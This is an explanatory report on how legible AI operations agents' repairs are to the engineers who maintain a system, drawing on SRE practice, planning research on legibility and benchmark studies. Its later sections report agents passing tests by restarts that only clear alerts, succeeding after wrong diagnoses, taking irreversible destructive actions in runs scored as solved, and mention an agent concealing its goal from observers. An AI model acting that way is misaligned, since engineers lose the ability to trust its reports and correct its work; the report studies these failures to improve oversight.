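# Legibility of AI agents' actions to the engineers responsible for a system

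## What an operations agent does and what engineers need to understand

An operations agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to software tools, that investigates failures in a running computer system and makes changes to repair them. Its actions are legible to the extent that the engineers responsible for the system can work out what the agent did, why, what state it left the system in, and how to change or undo the result. An illegible repair can restore the service and stop the alarms but leave the engineers unable to tell what changed or whether their next change will break the service again.

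Operations agents do part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping software services running. Engineers take turns being on call. According to *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the person on call must decide from a noisy stream of alerts whether anything is wrong, which symptoms belong together, what changed, how to fix it, and whether the service has recovered. Companies give agents some of this work mainly for speed. At Google, an outage lasts at least 20 to 30 minutes once a human is involved, according to *Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto, Walcer and Yang, 2022). *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports that agents in Microsoft's Azure network resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, in minutes rather than the hours people took. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they exclude the unfamiliar failures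 that take engineers longest.

### Incidents, mitigations and root causes

ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services, defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a reduction in its quality. Sachto and colleagues at Google reserve the word for problems that are too big for one person and need an immediate, organised response. ITIL's broader definition suits operations agents better, since much of their work is on minor failures that would never need a response team.

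Engineers usually learn of an incident from an alert, which monitoring software sends when a measurement crosses a set limit. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, in *Incident Management Guide*, advise engineers to base alerts on what customers experience, such as failed or slow requests, and to avoid alerting on a system's internal behaviour. This advice is sound because internal measurements often change without affecting customers. But an alert of this kind can't confirm that a repair worked, because it clears when customers stop experiencing the fault, even though the fault may still be there.

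*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) defines a mitigation as any action that reduces the impact of a breakage. Some mitigations, such as returning to the previous version of a program, moving traffic to another site, or adding more running copies, work against many kinds of outage. For Mace, their main advantage is that engineers can use them without fully understanding the outage. Sachto and colleagues compare a mitigation to a bucket that protects the floor under a leaking roof. The failed roofing is the root cause, and the rain is only the trigger.

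Engineers deliberately mitigate an outage before looking for its cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells responders in a major outage to first get the system working as well as it can. Time to repair, the usual measure of performance, ends in Google's practice when the customer impact ends, even if nobody has corrected the underlying fault. A mitigation that leaves the cause in place is therefore a normal first step, but the danger is that nobody goes on to fix the cause. Sachto and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on automated quick fixes can shorten the time to repair while teams ignore the underlying issue, and Crume and colleagues observe that outages left unchecked tend to return and accumulate.

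The term "root cause" makes failures sound simpler than they are. Google's chapter notes that several factors may cause a failure only in combination, and that engineers often cannot reproduce the failure in a live system to prove which factors mattered. In practice, they settle for probable causes.

### The agent's loop

Google's chapter describes human troubleshooting as a cycle. The engineer reads the telemetry (the measurements, logs and request records that a system emits), forms a hypothesis about the cause, tests it, and repeats. The engineer can test a hypothesis by comparing it with what the system already shows, or by "treating" the system, which means changing something under controlled conditions and watching what happens. Because these changes remain after the test, Google advises engineers to document each one, so that they can return to the original setup rather than end up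 with "an unknown hodge-podge configuration".

An operations agent runs the same cycle. A sample prompt in *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) gives the model tools for reading alerts, metrics, logs and request traces, and one for sending commands to Kubernetes, the software that runs and supervises many copies of a program across a group of machines. The model writes a thought, names a tool, supplies the input, and receives the result as an observation, which informs the next thought. It repeats this until it has identified the causes of the problem.

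That agent diagnoses and recommends, while others also act. Tian and colleagues give theirs 19 tools. Some only read, while others restart services, add or remove copies, return to an earlier version, change configuration, or alter the source code and deploy the result. Malik divides the work among several agents. One classifies the incident, another writes a plan with success criteria and stopping conditions, a third carries out the plan, and a fourth checks the outcome, watches for a relapse and reverses the change if the check fails.

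The check at the end of the loop determines what counts as a repair, and its strictness varies widely between designs. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) explains that Google's agent waits for a set period after acting and stops if the alert has cleared. Test suites for agents vary as much. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that ITBench counts a scenario as mitigated once its alert clears, while AIOpsLab does so once every service is up. The paper's own suite is stricter. Service must recover under continuing traffic, the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, protected data must be intact, and the agent must have stayed within its permitted scope.

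Scores on the harder tests are low enough that bad repairs could be common. The best configuration that Fu and colleagues tried passed 64.3% of the time on 20 tasks. In SRE-Marathon, the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents often located faults but almost never repaired them while they were active. The test is deliberately severe, with about sixty faults in an hour, most of them overlapping, and only four to twelve minutes to repair each one. The gap between diagnosis and repair also appears under gentler conditions. In R2Act, a study that Fu and colleagues cite, between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

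### Who approves and who acts

An agent's autonomy level determines how much of the loop it may complete alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade agents at Google from L0 to L4.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves the action | Who carries it out | Who handles novel, multi-step incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Human | Human | Human |
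| L2, partial | Automation | Human | Automation | Human |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation, for bounded and well-defined cases | Automation | Human |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

Google's paper describes the lowest level as entirely human-driven in its text, but its table includes automated monitoring at that level. The important step is from L2 to L3. At L2, an engineer sees each proposed change before it happens and can refuse it. At L3, the agent makes kinds of changes that people have already judged safe enough, without anyone approving the particular change, and the engineers on call may get a notification. An L4 agent also plans and revises a whole sequence of actions, including for incidents that no written procedure covers.

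The same level number can mean different things at different companies. Malik's scale for Azure also runs from 0 to 4, but an agent at level 1 acts with prior human approval, which is Google's L2. At Azure's level 2, the agent acts alone and a human reviews the action afterwards. An engineer who hears that an agent runs "at level 2" therefore needs to know which company's scale is being used.

The level also determines when someone has to understand the agent's work. At L2, an approver needs to understand a change before it takes effect, while the outage is still happening. At L3 and above, an engineer may first see the change days later, while working on something else.

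### Declared configuration and the checkout example

Many teams keep a written statement of how their system should be set up, such as how many copies of each program to run, how much memory each one gets, and how long a request may wait. This declared configuration is kept in files that record every revision. A deployment reads the files and makes the running system match. If a person or an agent changes the running system directly, it no longer matches the files, and engineers call the difference configuration drift. *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap*, an article from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, says any operational decision must take into account, among other things, what should exist according to Terraform, a common tool for declaring infrastructure, and what actually exists.

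Drift is often deliberate. A direct change to the running system can take effect in seconds, while a change to the files may have to pass review, testing and a gradual rollout. Few engineers would wait for that while customers are locked out. But the direct change lasts only until the next deployment overwrites it with the declared values.

An invented example shows what this does to an agent's repair. An online shop runs a checkout service as 6 replicas (running copies). Each replica can hold 40 database connections, so the service can hold 240 in all, and it needs 200. A deployment then cuts the limit to 20 per replica, which leaves the service with only 120. Requests queue for a free connection, many of them time out, and an alert fires. The fault is an ordinary one. Fu and colleagues build some of their test faults by changing connections, timeouts and replica counts, and configuration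 bugs account for 12.5% of incidents in the production data from which Tian and colleagues take their mix of faults.

In version A, the agent restarts the service, but nothing improves because the restarted replicas read the same setting of 20 connections each. It then raises the request timeout from 2 seconds to 10. This helps little, because there are still too few connections and requests wait longer for one. Finally, it doubles the replicas to 12, which gives 12 × 20 = 240 connections. Checkout recovers and the alert clears.

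In **version B**, the agent compares the recent deployment with the one before it, finds the reduced setting, and restores it to 40. Six replicas again hold 240 connections, and checkout recovers. But the agent changes only the running system, so the setting is still 20 in the declared configuration.

| Moment | Running system | Connections available (200 needed) | Declared configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
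| Before the fault | 6 replicas × 40 | 240 | 6 × 40 |
| After the faulty deployment | 6 replicas × 20 | 120 | 6 × 20 |
| After version A | 12 replicas × 20 | 240 | 6 × 20 |
| After version B | 6 replicas × 40 | 240 | 6 × 20 |
| After the next routine deployment, in either version | 6 replicas × 20 | 120 | 6 × 20 |

Versions A and B end in the same row of the table. In version A, the agent relieves the symptoms and the system recovers, but the root cause remains. In version B, the agent corrects the setting that failed, but nobody can maintain the repair because it does not appear in the files the engineers work from.

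The second outage may well be harder to diagnose than the first. Google's chapter recommends looking early at the most recent change to the system, which here is a routine deployment, perhaps a change of wording on the payment page. The engineers will suspect the new wording. Rolling back to the previous release, the most common generic mitigation, won't help because that release also declares 6 replicas with 20 connections each.

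Current tests would not reliably catch either repair. Both versions clear the alert, which is enough to pass under ITBench's rule. Fu and colleagues describe a stricter check that includes restarting the affected service, but a change to the live settings can survive a restart and still be lost when the service is deployed again. Under this check, version A's result would depend on whether the task allowed the agent to add replicas.

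### Four questions about a repair

A repair is legible to the extent that the responsible engineers can answer four questions about it, correctly and in the time they have.

1. **What changed?** The answer has to cover the whole repair, including the attempts that did not work. In version A the agent restarted the service, lengthened the timeout and added replicas. A report that mentioned only the replicas would leave a 10-second timeout in place with no explanation.
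2. **Why?** Engineers need the agent's reason for acting and also the reason the action worked. "The service was short of capacity, so the agent added some" sounds right for version A and would mislead anyone who read it. Demand never rose. The extra replicas helped because each one brought 20 more connections.
3. **What state is the system in now?** This takes in the running system, the declared configuration and any difference between them. It also includes whether the repair is a stopgap. After version A the honest answer is that the original fault is still present and the next deployment will expose it.
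4. **How can we alter or undo it?** For version A the safe course is to set the connections to 40 in the declared configuration and deploy, which also brings the replicas back to 6, and then to make sure the timeout has returned to 2 seconds. An engineer who adjusts the live system by hand can go wrong in either direction. Removing the extra replicas first brings the outage back. Raising the connections first allows 12 × 40 = 480 of them, possibly more than the database will accept.

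The questions depend on one another. Engineers can't safely undo a change without knowing what depends on it, so a bare list of commands rarely answers the fourth question.

Engineers had trouble understanding automated actions before language models arrived. In *Making your Automation a Better Team Player*, Nolan (2023) calls this automation surprise, when an operator asks "Why did it do that!?" Her examples are of ordinary automation, such as software upgrades that install themselves on every machine at about the same time without notice. She proposes judging a tool by how well it helps operators build an accurate mental model of the system. Agents add to the difficulty because, unlike scripts, they may not take the same steps each time. The CNCF article, based on discussions among senior engineers at an event in Bengaluru, lists agents that confidently fix the wrong thing and agents whose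 reasoning nobody can reconstruct afterwards, but gives no data on how often these problems occur.

The word "legibility" appeared early in agent governance, in a section headed "Legibility of Agent Activity" in OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. They argue that users who know more about an agent's actions and reasoning can more easily notice problems and step in. They suggest showing users the agent's written reasoning, but caution that models do not always rely on it and that it may grow too long for anyone to follow. They also recommend a ledger of the agent's actions, and say that actions that can be reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

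Their reader is the user who set the agent's goal. In operations, the person who most needs the answers may have had no part in the incident, such as a colleague on the next shift or whoever runs the deployment that undoes the repair. Researchers in automated planning use "legible" even more narrowly, for behaviour that reveals an agent's goal to an observer. Someone observing version A could easily tell that the agent's goal is to get checkout working, but could still miss everything the next engineer needs to know.

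### Correctness, auditability and interpretability

Correctness concerns whether the repair was the right one. Version B is correct about the cause but still fails the engineers. Version A could be perfectly legible if the agent noted that it had doubled the replicas on the live system as a stopgap, that the connection setting was still too low, and that the next deployment would bring the fault back. Most on-call engineers would probably rather inherit Version A with that note, because they could finish the repair in the morning. An agent can also reach a correct diagnosis without good reasons. Fu and colleagues report that root-cause accuracy reached 0.76 on the Cloud-OpsBench test while the "evidence-closure rate" was only 0.38, which they take as a sign that diagnoses often lack grounding.

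A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for others to reconstruct and judge what happened. For instance, Malik's agents write every use of a tool, with its inputs and effects, to a record that nobody can alter. Such a record helps make the agents' actions legible but isn't enough on its own. In version B, the log might contain a single accurate line showing that the setting changed from 20 to 40. An investigator who knew to look would find it in a minute, but the engineer preparing the next deployment has no reason to check the log, and nothing in the files indicates that the setting was changed.

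Model interpretability is the study of the computations inside an AI model. Shavit and colleagues mention one interpretability method, probing a model's internal representations, as a possible supplement to written reasoning, but call such methods nascent. Better methods might help with part of the second question, the agent's real reason for acting. They would not show how many replicas are running or what configuration is declared. Engineers can learn both by inspecting the system, without knowing the model's internals, provided they know that an agent has acted on it.

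## Formal definitions of legible, predictable and explicable behaviour

Automated planning is the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal. Its researchers have studied when a person watching an agent can make sense of what it does. Their central idea is that an action is hard to interpret when the agent's model of the task differs from the observer's. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) based *Explicability?*, their survey of the field's overlapping terms, on this idea. Most of the examples are robots, but Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the methods also suit software agents.

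### The agent's problem and the observer's

A planning problem consists of a domain, a current state and a goal. The domain lists the available actions and each action's preconditions, effects and cost. The current state is the set of facts that hold now, and the goal is the set of facts that should hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost.

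The agent plans with its own version of the problem. The observer judges the plan against her version, which contains what she believes about the agent's abilities, situation and aims. Researchers call this the observer model. In version B of the checkout repair, where the agent restored the connection limit on the running system only, the two versions might look like this:

| Part of the problem | Agent's version | Engineer's version |
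|---|---|---|
| Domain | An operator can change the live limit in seconds | The same |
| Current state | The limit is 20 on the running system and 20 in the declared configuration | The limit is 40 in both |
| Goal | Checkout works | Checkout works, and still works after the next deployment |

An engineer who thinks the limit is already 40 will see no point in the agent setting it to 40, even though the step makes sense in the agent's model of the problem.

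Chakraborti and colleagues also count the observer's planning ability and what she can see as parts of the observer model. If she receives only a notice that some setting changed, she can't tell whether the agent restored a connection limit or lengthened a timeout.

### Explicability, predictability and goal legibility

Explicability measures how close a plan is to what the observer expects when she knows the agent's goal. A plan is fully explicable if it would also be a good plan in her version of the problem, which usually means one with the lowest possible cost. Any cost above that minimum can serve as a measure of how odd the plan looks to her.

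Predictability also assumes a known goal, but it concerns what the agent will do next. Behaviour is more predictable when the steps so far leave fewer ways to finish the plan.

Goal legibility applies when the observer has several possible goals in mind. A plan is legible to the extent that its steps rule out the wrong goals. Planning researchers use the word "legible" in this narrower sense.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a grid of squares and cannot go backwards. When the grid has three possible goals, the robot's behaviour is legible if its first move points to one of them, but not if that move is consistent with all three.

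An observer who knows the robot's goal expects it to go straight there. If the robot takes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall, an observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable. The detour is still predictable, because once the robot has set off there is only one way to finish. When several routes are equally short, all of them are explicable, but the observer may not be able to predict which one the robot will take.

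These judgements can change as the plan unfolds. For example, taking a healthy server out of service seems unreasonable until the agent uses that server to test a fix.

Papers use different terms for similar concepts. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues call a similar property explicability.

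### Inferring a goal from actions

The usual mathematics of goal legibility comes from Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They modelled an observer who assumes that a robot acts efficiently. Such an observer can reason from a known goal to the expected movement, or from a movement to the likely goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 article writes the inference from movement to goal as Bayes' rule:

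P(goal | actions so far) ∝ P(actions so far | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before watching. P(actions so far | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way. The left side is the posterior, the probability she gives the goal after watching. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the posteriors, she multiplies prior by likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to 1.

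Suppose an engineer thinks that the agent working on checkout has one of three aims, all equally likely beforehand. Its true aim is to relieve a shortage of connections. With invented likelihoods, her beliefs after two possible actions are:

| Possible aim | Prior | Likelihood of doubling the replicas | Posterior | Likelihood of restoring the connection limit | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
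| Relieve a connection shortage | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Prepare for traffic | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Replace bad machines | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The priors are equal, so they cancel out, and the first posterior is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.31. Doubling the replicas therefore makes the engineer slightly less sure of the true aim, and her best guess is that the agent is preparing for traffic. If she acts on that guess and removes the extra replicas when traffic is quiet, she may bring the outage back. Restoring the limit leaves her 88% sure of the true aim.

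*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a paper on robots that help a person complete a task, scores a single action more simply, by dividing its likelihood under the robot's goal by its highest likelihood under any competing goal. Restoring the limit scores 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and doubling the replicas scores 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6. A score below 1 means the action is more likely under some competing goal.

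The posterior also depends on the observer's priors, so an action is legible only relative to a particular observer. An on-call engineer who has just read the checkout alert might start with priors of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. After the agent doubles the replicas, she gives the true aim a probability of 0.71, up from 0.7, so she learns almost nothing from the action. A colleague on the next shift who starts from equal priors infers the wrong aim from the same action.

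Researchers usually derive the likelihoods from costs. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises, so each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. A step that would be a detour on the way to a goal is therefore evidence against that goal. The cost can be the length of the path for a robot's hand, but for a repair it would have to combine time, risk and money, and engineers may weigh these differently.

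### Clear signals and confusing ones

Efficiency and legibility can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a robot reaching for one of two objects side by side. A straight reach is the most efficient, but it leaves the target unclear until late in the movement. Curving away from the other object early on is less efficient but more legible. The paper scores a path by averaging the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (September 2026), which studies robots passing people in hallways, still uses the same basic definitions.

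Early clarity is most useful to someone supervising a repair during the outage, because an engineer who reads the record a week later can see all the steps at once. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the final state often reveals the goal anyway. That isn't always true of repairs, since twelve running replicas are compatible with all three aims in the table.

An agent can exaggerate too much. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), moderate exaggeration helped people infer a robot's goal, but beyond a limit the movement confused them and their confidence fell. Bayes' rule alone doesn't predict this, because the true goal still gets a high posterior probability if a strange action is very unlikely under that goal and even less likely under the others.

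*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) fixes the problem by adding the hypothesis that the observer doesn't know what the agent is doing, perhaps because it is malfunctioning or pursuing something she hasn't thought of. Under this "unknown" hypothesis, every possible behaviour has the same small probability. Explicability is the total probability that remains for the other hypotheses, and goal legibility is the part of that total that falls on the true goal. An inexplicable plan is therefore also illegible.

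The agent might respond to the checkout outage by switching off the shop's sales reports, which use the same database. If the likelihoods of this action under the three aims are 0.02, 0.001 and 0.001, an engineer who considers only those aims would be 91% sure that the agent wanted to free connections. If she also considers the unknown hypothesis, with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.05, and gives each of the three aims a prior of 0.3, her belief in the true aim drops to 52% and the unknown hypothesis gets 43%. This lower confidence seems closer to how an engineer would react.

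A small experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues supports the idea. They showed people a robot's path through an office. The path made it impossible for the robot to reach the mail, so under the older definition of legibility, with coffee and mail as the only candidate goals, it clearly indicated coffee. But the map also contained a plant and a bin, and the instructions said that the robot might have other tasks. Of 30 people, 27 concluded that the robot's goal was neither the coffee nor the mail. When the robot took a more ordinary path, 28 of 31 people correctly chose coffee.

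The same paper reports that 22 people found a path slightly more surprising when better ones were available, with an average surprise rating of 8.2 out of 10, compared with 7.6 otherwise. If the effect holds for repairs, doubling the replicas would surprise engineers more when a simple rollback was available.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

An agent whose plan looks wrong to an observer can try to correct the observer's model. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier planning systems for explaining decisions only in terms of their own model, which they call a "soliloquy". In their method, the agent looks for the smallest set of facts that would make its plan optimal in the observer's model. The search starts from the observer's model and changes one fact at a time towards the agent's model, stopping when the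 agent's plan becomes optimal.

Their example is a Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, move and put the block down, so the tucking looks like a wasted step. Knowing that the robot must tuck its arm before moving is enough to justify the step.

A minimal explanation can fail when the person learns more about the robot. If they learn that the robot must also lower its torso, but don't know that tucking the arm does this automatically, the plan seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of explanation, called monotonic, which contains enough facts that no further correction to the observer's model can make the plan look wrong again. For the Fetch robot, a monotonic explanation states that moving requires a lowered torso and that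 tucking the arm lowers it.

The distinction matters for version B. The engineer believed that the limit was 40 both on the running system and in the declared configuration. The smallest explanation is that the running limit had fallen to 20. Given that explanation, restoring the limit looks right to her, but she still believes that the files declare 40. When she finds out that they declare 20, the repair no longer meets the goal she had in mind. A monotonic explanation would have to include the value in the files and the fact that the agent was only trying to get checkout working for now. She would then know what remained to be done.

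Shorter explanations are still attractive because the full list of differences between two models may be very long. Chakraborti and colleagues tested their method on standard planning puzzles, deleting facts at random to imitate a person's incomplete knowledge. In a block-stacking puzzle with ten missing facts, two or three were enough for a minimal explanation and three to five for a monotonic one. But the search slowed sharply as the models diverged. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. An agent could run this search after an outage, but could hardly do so while an engineer was waiting to approve a change.

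Several explanations may also be equally short. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value such explanations differently, even when they are equivalent in theory. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to which facts an engineer needs.

Model reconciliation has a more serious weakness when the agent is mistaken, because the method treats the agent's model as correct and brings the observer's model closer to it. In version A, the agent might wrongly believe that demand has outgrown six replicas. Telling the engineer this would make the doubling look optimal, but it would also give her the same false belief. Chakraborti and colleagues recognise that the true model may be unknown, and suggest that the agent then consider several models and refine them in dialogue with the person. They also allow the person to dispute the agent's model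 and have it corrected.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) starts from a person's question about a plan. The person adds a constraint to the problem, such as "do not add replicas", and compares the resulting plan with the original. If the engineer had added that constraint in version A, the agent might have had to look for another remedy and found the reduced connection limit. But she has to suspect the right step before she can ask about it.

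### Acting as expected or explaining a surprise

Instead of explaining a surprising plan, an agent can choose one that the observer already expects. The expected plan is usually worse than the agent's best one, because it may be slower or riskier, and sometimes it won't work at all. Sreedharan and colleagues, in their 2024 book, describe "balanced planning", in which the agent weighs the burden of an explanation against how much worse the more expected plan is.

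For checkout, the expected response to a faulty deployment is to roll it back. Suppose that takes ten minutes, while editing the live limit takes one minute and needs an explanation that each engineer spends three minutes reading. The edit takes less time in total than the rollback if one engineer reads the explanation (four minutes), but more if four do (thirteen minutes). A repair that one engineer can easily follow may therefore be a poor choice for a large team. Adding the times together assumes that a minute of outage matters as much as a minute of reading, which few businesses would accept, so someone has to decide how to weigh the two.

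An agent can also combine the approaches by including steps that inform the observer as it works. For example, it could post a comparison of the last two deployments before changing the limit. The 2018 survey calls such steps explanatory actions. The observer could not have predicted them, but they can make the whole plan explicable.

Sreedharan and colleagues observe in their 2020 paper that an agent that always does what people expect can reinforce their mistaken beliefs about it, and they compare such behaviour to a white lie. For example, if an agent always rolled back because engineers expected it to, they would never learn what else it could do. An agent can also use the mathematics of legibility in reverse to conceal its goal, by choosing actions that keep as many goals as possible plausible.

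### Applying the measures to an engineering team

All these methods need the observer's model, which an operations agent would have to estimate. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the agent already had the person's model, written in the same formal language as its own. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that earlier work on legible robot motion relied on observer models built by hand, and aims to learn them instead. For movement, the assumption that people expect short paths supplies much of the model. Repairs are closer to task planning, where, as the 2018 survey warns, people's expectations differ so much that a model learned from a crowd may not fit any individual.

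The 2024 book covers cases where the agent has only an incomplete model of the observer, a substitute learned from data, or a typical user's model. Each uncertain fact doubles the number of possible observer models, so an agent that is unsure whether an engineer knows each of ten facts faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

Members of a team also hold different models. The engineer on call knows about the alert, the database specialist knows how many connections the database accepts, and the person preparing the next release may know neither. An explanation that is minimal for one of them can be useless to another. A single explanation for everyone would have to include every fact that any of them lacked, making it longer. Most of this research also covers one passive observer and a single encounter, whereas engineers act on the system themselves and see many repairs over the years.

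Even with a perfect observer model, these measures would not be sufficient, because none of them measures whether anyone can maintain the resulting system. Restoring the connection limit is the more legible of the two checkout actions, and an engineer who knew about the reduced limit would also find it explicable. But in version B, the next deployment undoes the change. If the agent had also corrected the declared configuration, the step that restored the live limit would have had the same legibility score.

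The difficulty comes from how planners define success. Sreedharan and colleagues explain in their book that a goal usually names only a few facts, and any state in which those facts hold satisfies it. If the goal is a working checkout, it doesn't matter that the timeout is still 10 seconds or that the files still declare 20 connections. Engineers could add conditions to the goal, such as "the running system matches the declared configuration", and version B would then fail as a plan. But they would have to know which conditions future maintenance depends on and write them down before the agent starts work.

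## How a successful repair becomes hard to follow

At least five things can make a successful repair hard for engineers to follow. Researchers have measured parts of each, but none of the agent studies tested whether the engineers responsible for a system could explain a repair or safely change it.

| Cause | What the repair leaves behind | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging success by recovery alone | A working service with a wrong or missing explanation | Measured on test systems |
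| Trial and error | Changes that did not help | Failed attempts measured, leftovers inferred |
| Changing only the running system | Files that no longer describe the system | Documented for human engineers, inferred for agents |
| Shortened context and handovers | Actions without their reasons | Loss of instructions measured, loss of reasons inferred |
| Many changes close together | Several possible explanations for one recovery | Overlapping faults measured, confusion inferred |

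### Judging success by recovery alone

An agent can stop as soon as its final check passes, whether or not it has found the cause. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a loop that only restarts programs can "solve" 8 of 18 mitigation problems in the ITBench test suite, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect.

SREGym is a stricter suite of 90 failure problems on live Kubernetes systems. Of these, 34 come from older suites and 43 are new but similar. The other 13 cover kinds of failure that the older suites lacked, such as faulty disks and self-sustaining overloads. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system and submits again when it has finished.

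A language model grades each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the diagnosis names the right component, fault and extent. A diagnosis needs seven points to pass. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95% of a sample of 100 diagnoses. A separate test of the repair checks that the service has recovered and that the original fault is gone, so a repair that only relieves the symptoms should not pass.

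Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for operations work, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Stratus ran with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each combination of agent and model tried every problem three times on a quiet system and three times with "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves.

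| Agent and model | Noise | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Share of successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 89% | 62% | 30% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 77% | 44% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 68% | 22% | 32% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 70% | 25% | 36% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 84% | 54% | 20% |
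| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 86% | 60% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 76% | 35% | 16% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 78% | 39% | 26% |

Mitigation succeeded in 68% to 89% of cases when the initial diagnosis was correct, and in 22% to 62% when it was wrong. Even so, between 16% and 36% of successful repairs began with a wrong diagnosis, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the published success rates. Noise raised that share for every combination. Some of the diagnoses marked wrong were partly right, since even a score of six out of nine counts as a fail.

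Successful repairs more often began with a wrong diagnosis when the failure was one of the 13 new kinds. Without noise, the initial diagnosis was wrong in 16 of 23 successful repairs by Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, 18 of 29 by Claude Code and 10 of 16 by Codex. These numbers are small, but engineers most need an explanation when a failure is unfamiliar.

Clark and colleagues saw two common patterns behind these successes. Often the agent matched a known symptom to a remedy that worked, without understanding the root cause. In other cases it noticed that the failure persisted, formed new hypotheses and corrected its diagnosis as it kept trying. They don't report how often each pattern occurred.

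An engineer who reads the record later may find no correct explanation in it if a familiar remedy happened to work. If the agent corrected itself, the right explanation may be somewhere in the trace, but the diagnosis it submitted is still wrong.

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 shows signs of self-correction. Without noise, it averaged 3.82 mitigation attempts after a wrong diagnosis, with 66 read commands to inspect the system during them, compared with 1.88 attempts and 17 read commands after a right one. With noise, the difference in attempts almost disappears, and with Kimi K2.5 there is hardly any difference in either setting. Repeated attempts therefore probably explain less of the success in those cases.

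In the self-sustaining overload problems, a bad application setting combines with a tight limit on processor or memory use. Agents sometimes restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs. They almost never found the limit, which produces no errors, and no agent worked out how the two faults interacted. Engineers would be left with a working service and a hidden limit that could contribute to the next overload.

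SREGym does not measure human understanding, and Clark and colleagues describe no check for unnecessary changes. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) goes a little further by defining, for each scenario, what counts as damage outside the scope of the repair, but a needless change that broke nothing would presumably still pass.

Tests of diagnosis have a similar weakness if they score only the final answer. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 reached a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another. An audit of such diagnoses found that only 5% rested on valid evidence that the scoring had overlooked. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites a similar gap in the OpenRCA 2.0 test, where agents correctly named a faulty service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the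 time.

Coding agents also sometimes reach a correct patch through chaotic or unverified steps. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study called AgentLens, which found this in 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model. Training that rewards only correct answers would not discourage such steps.

### Damage in runs that count as solved

A passing result can also conceal harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs by agents working on software, computer terminals and biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Two language models then classified the mistakes and judged whether the agents had done anything unsafe.

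Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. Based on the published counts, agents solved about 1,150 runs, so the rate was roughly 0.3% to 1.2%. That is low for a single task, but at the higher rate, an agent that handled 500 incidents a year would do lasting damage about six times a year while appearing to succeed. None of these were operations agents, so the rate in operations could be quite different.

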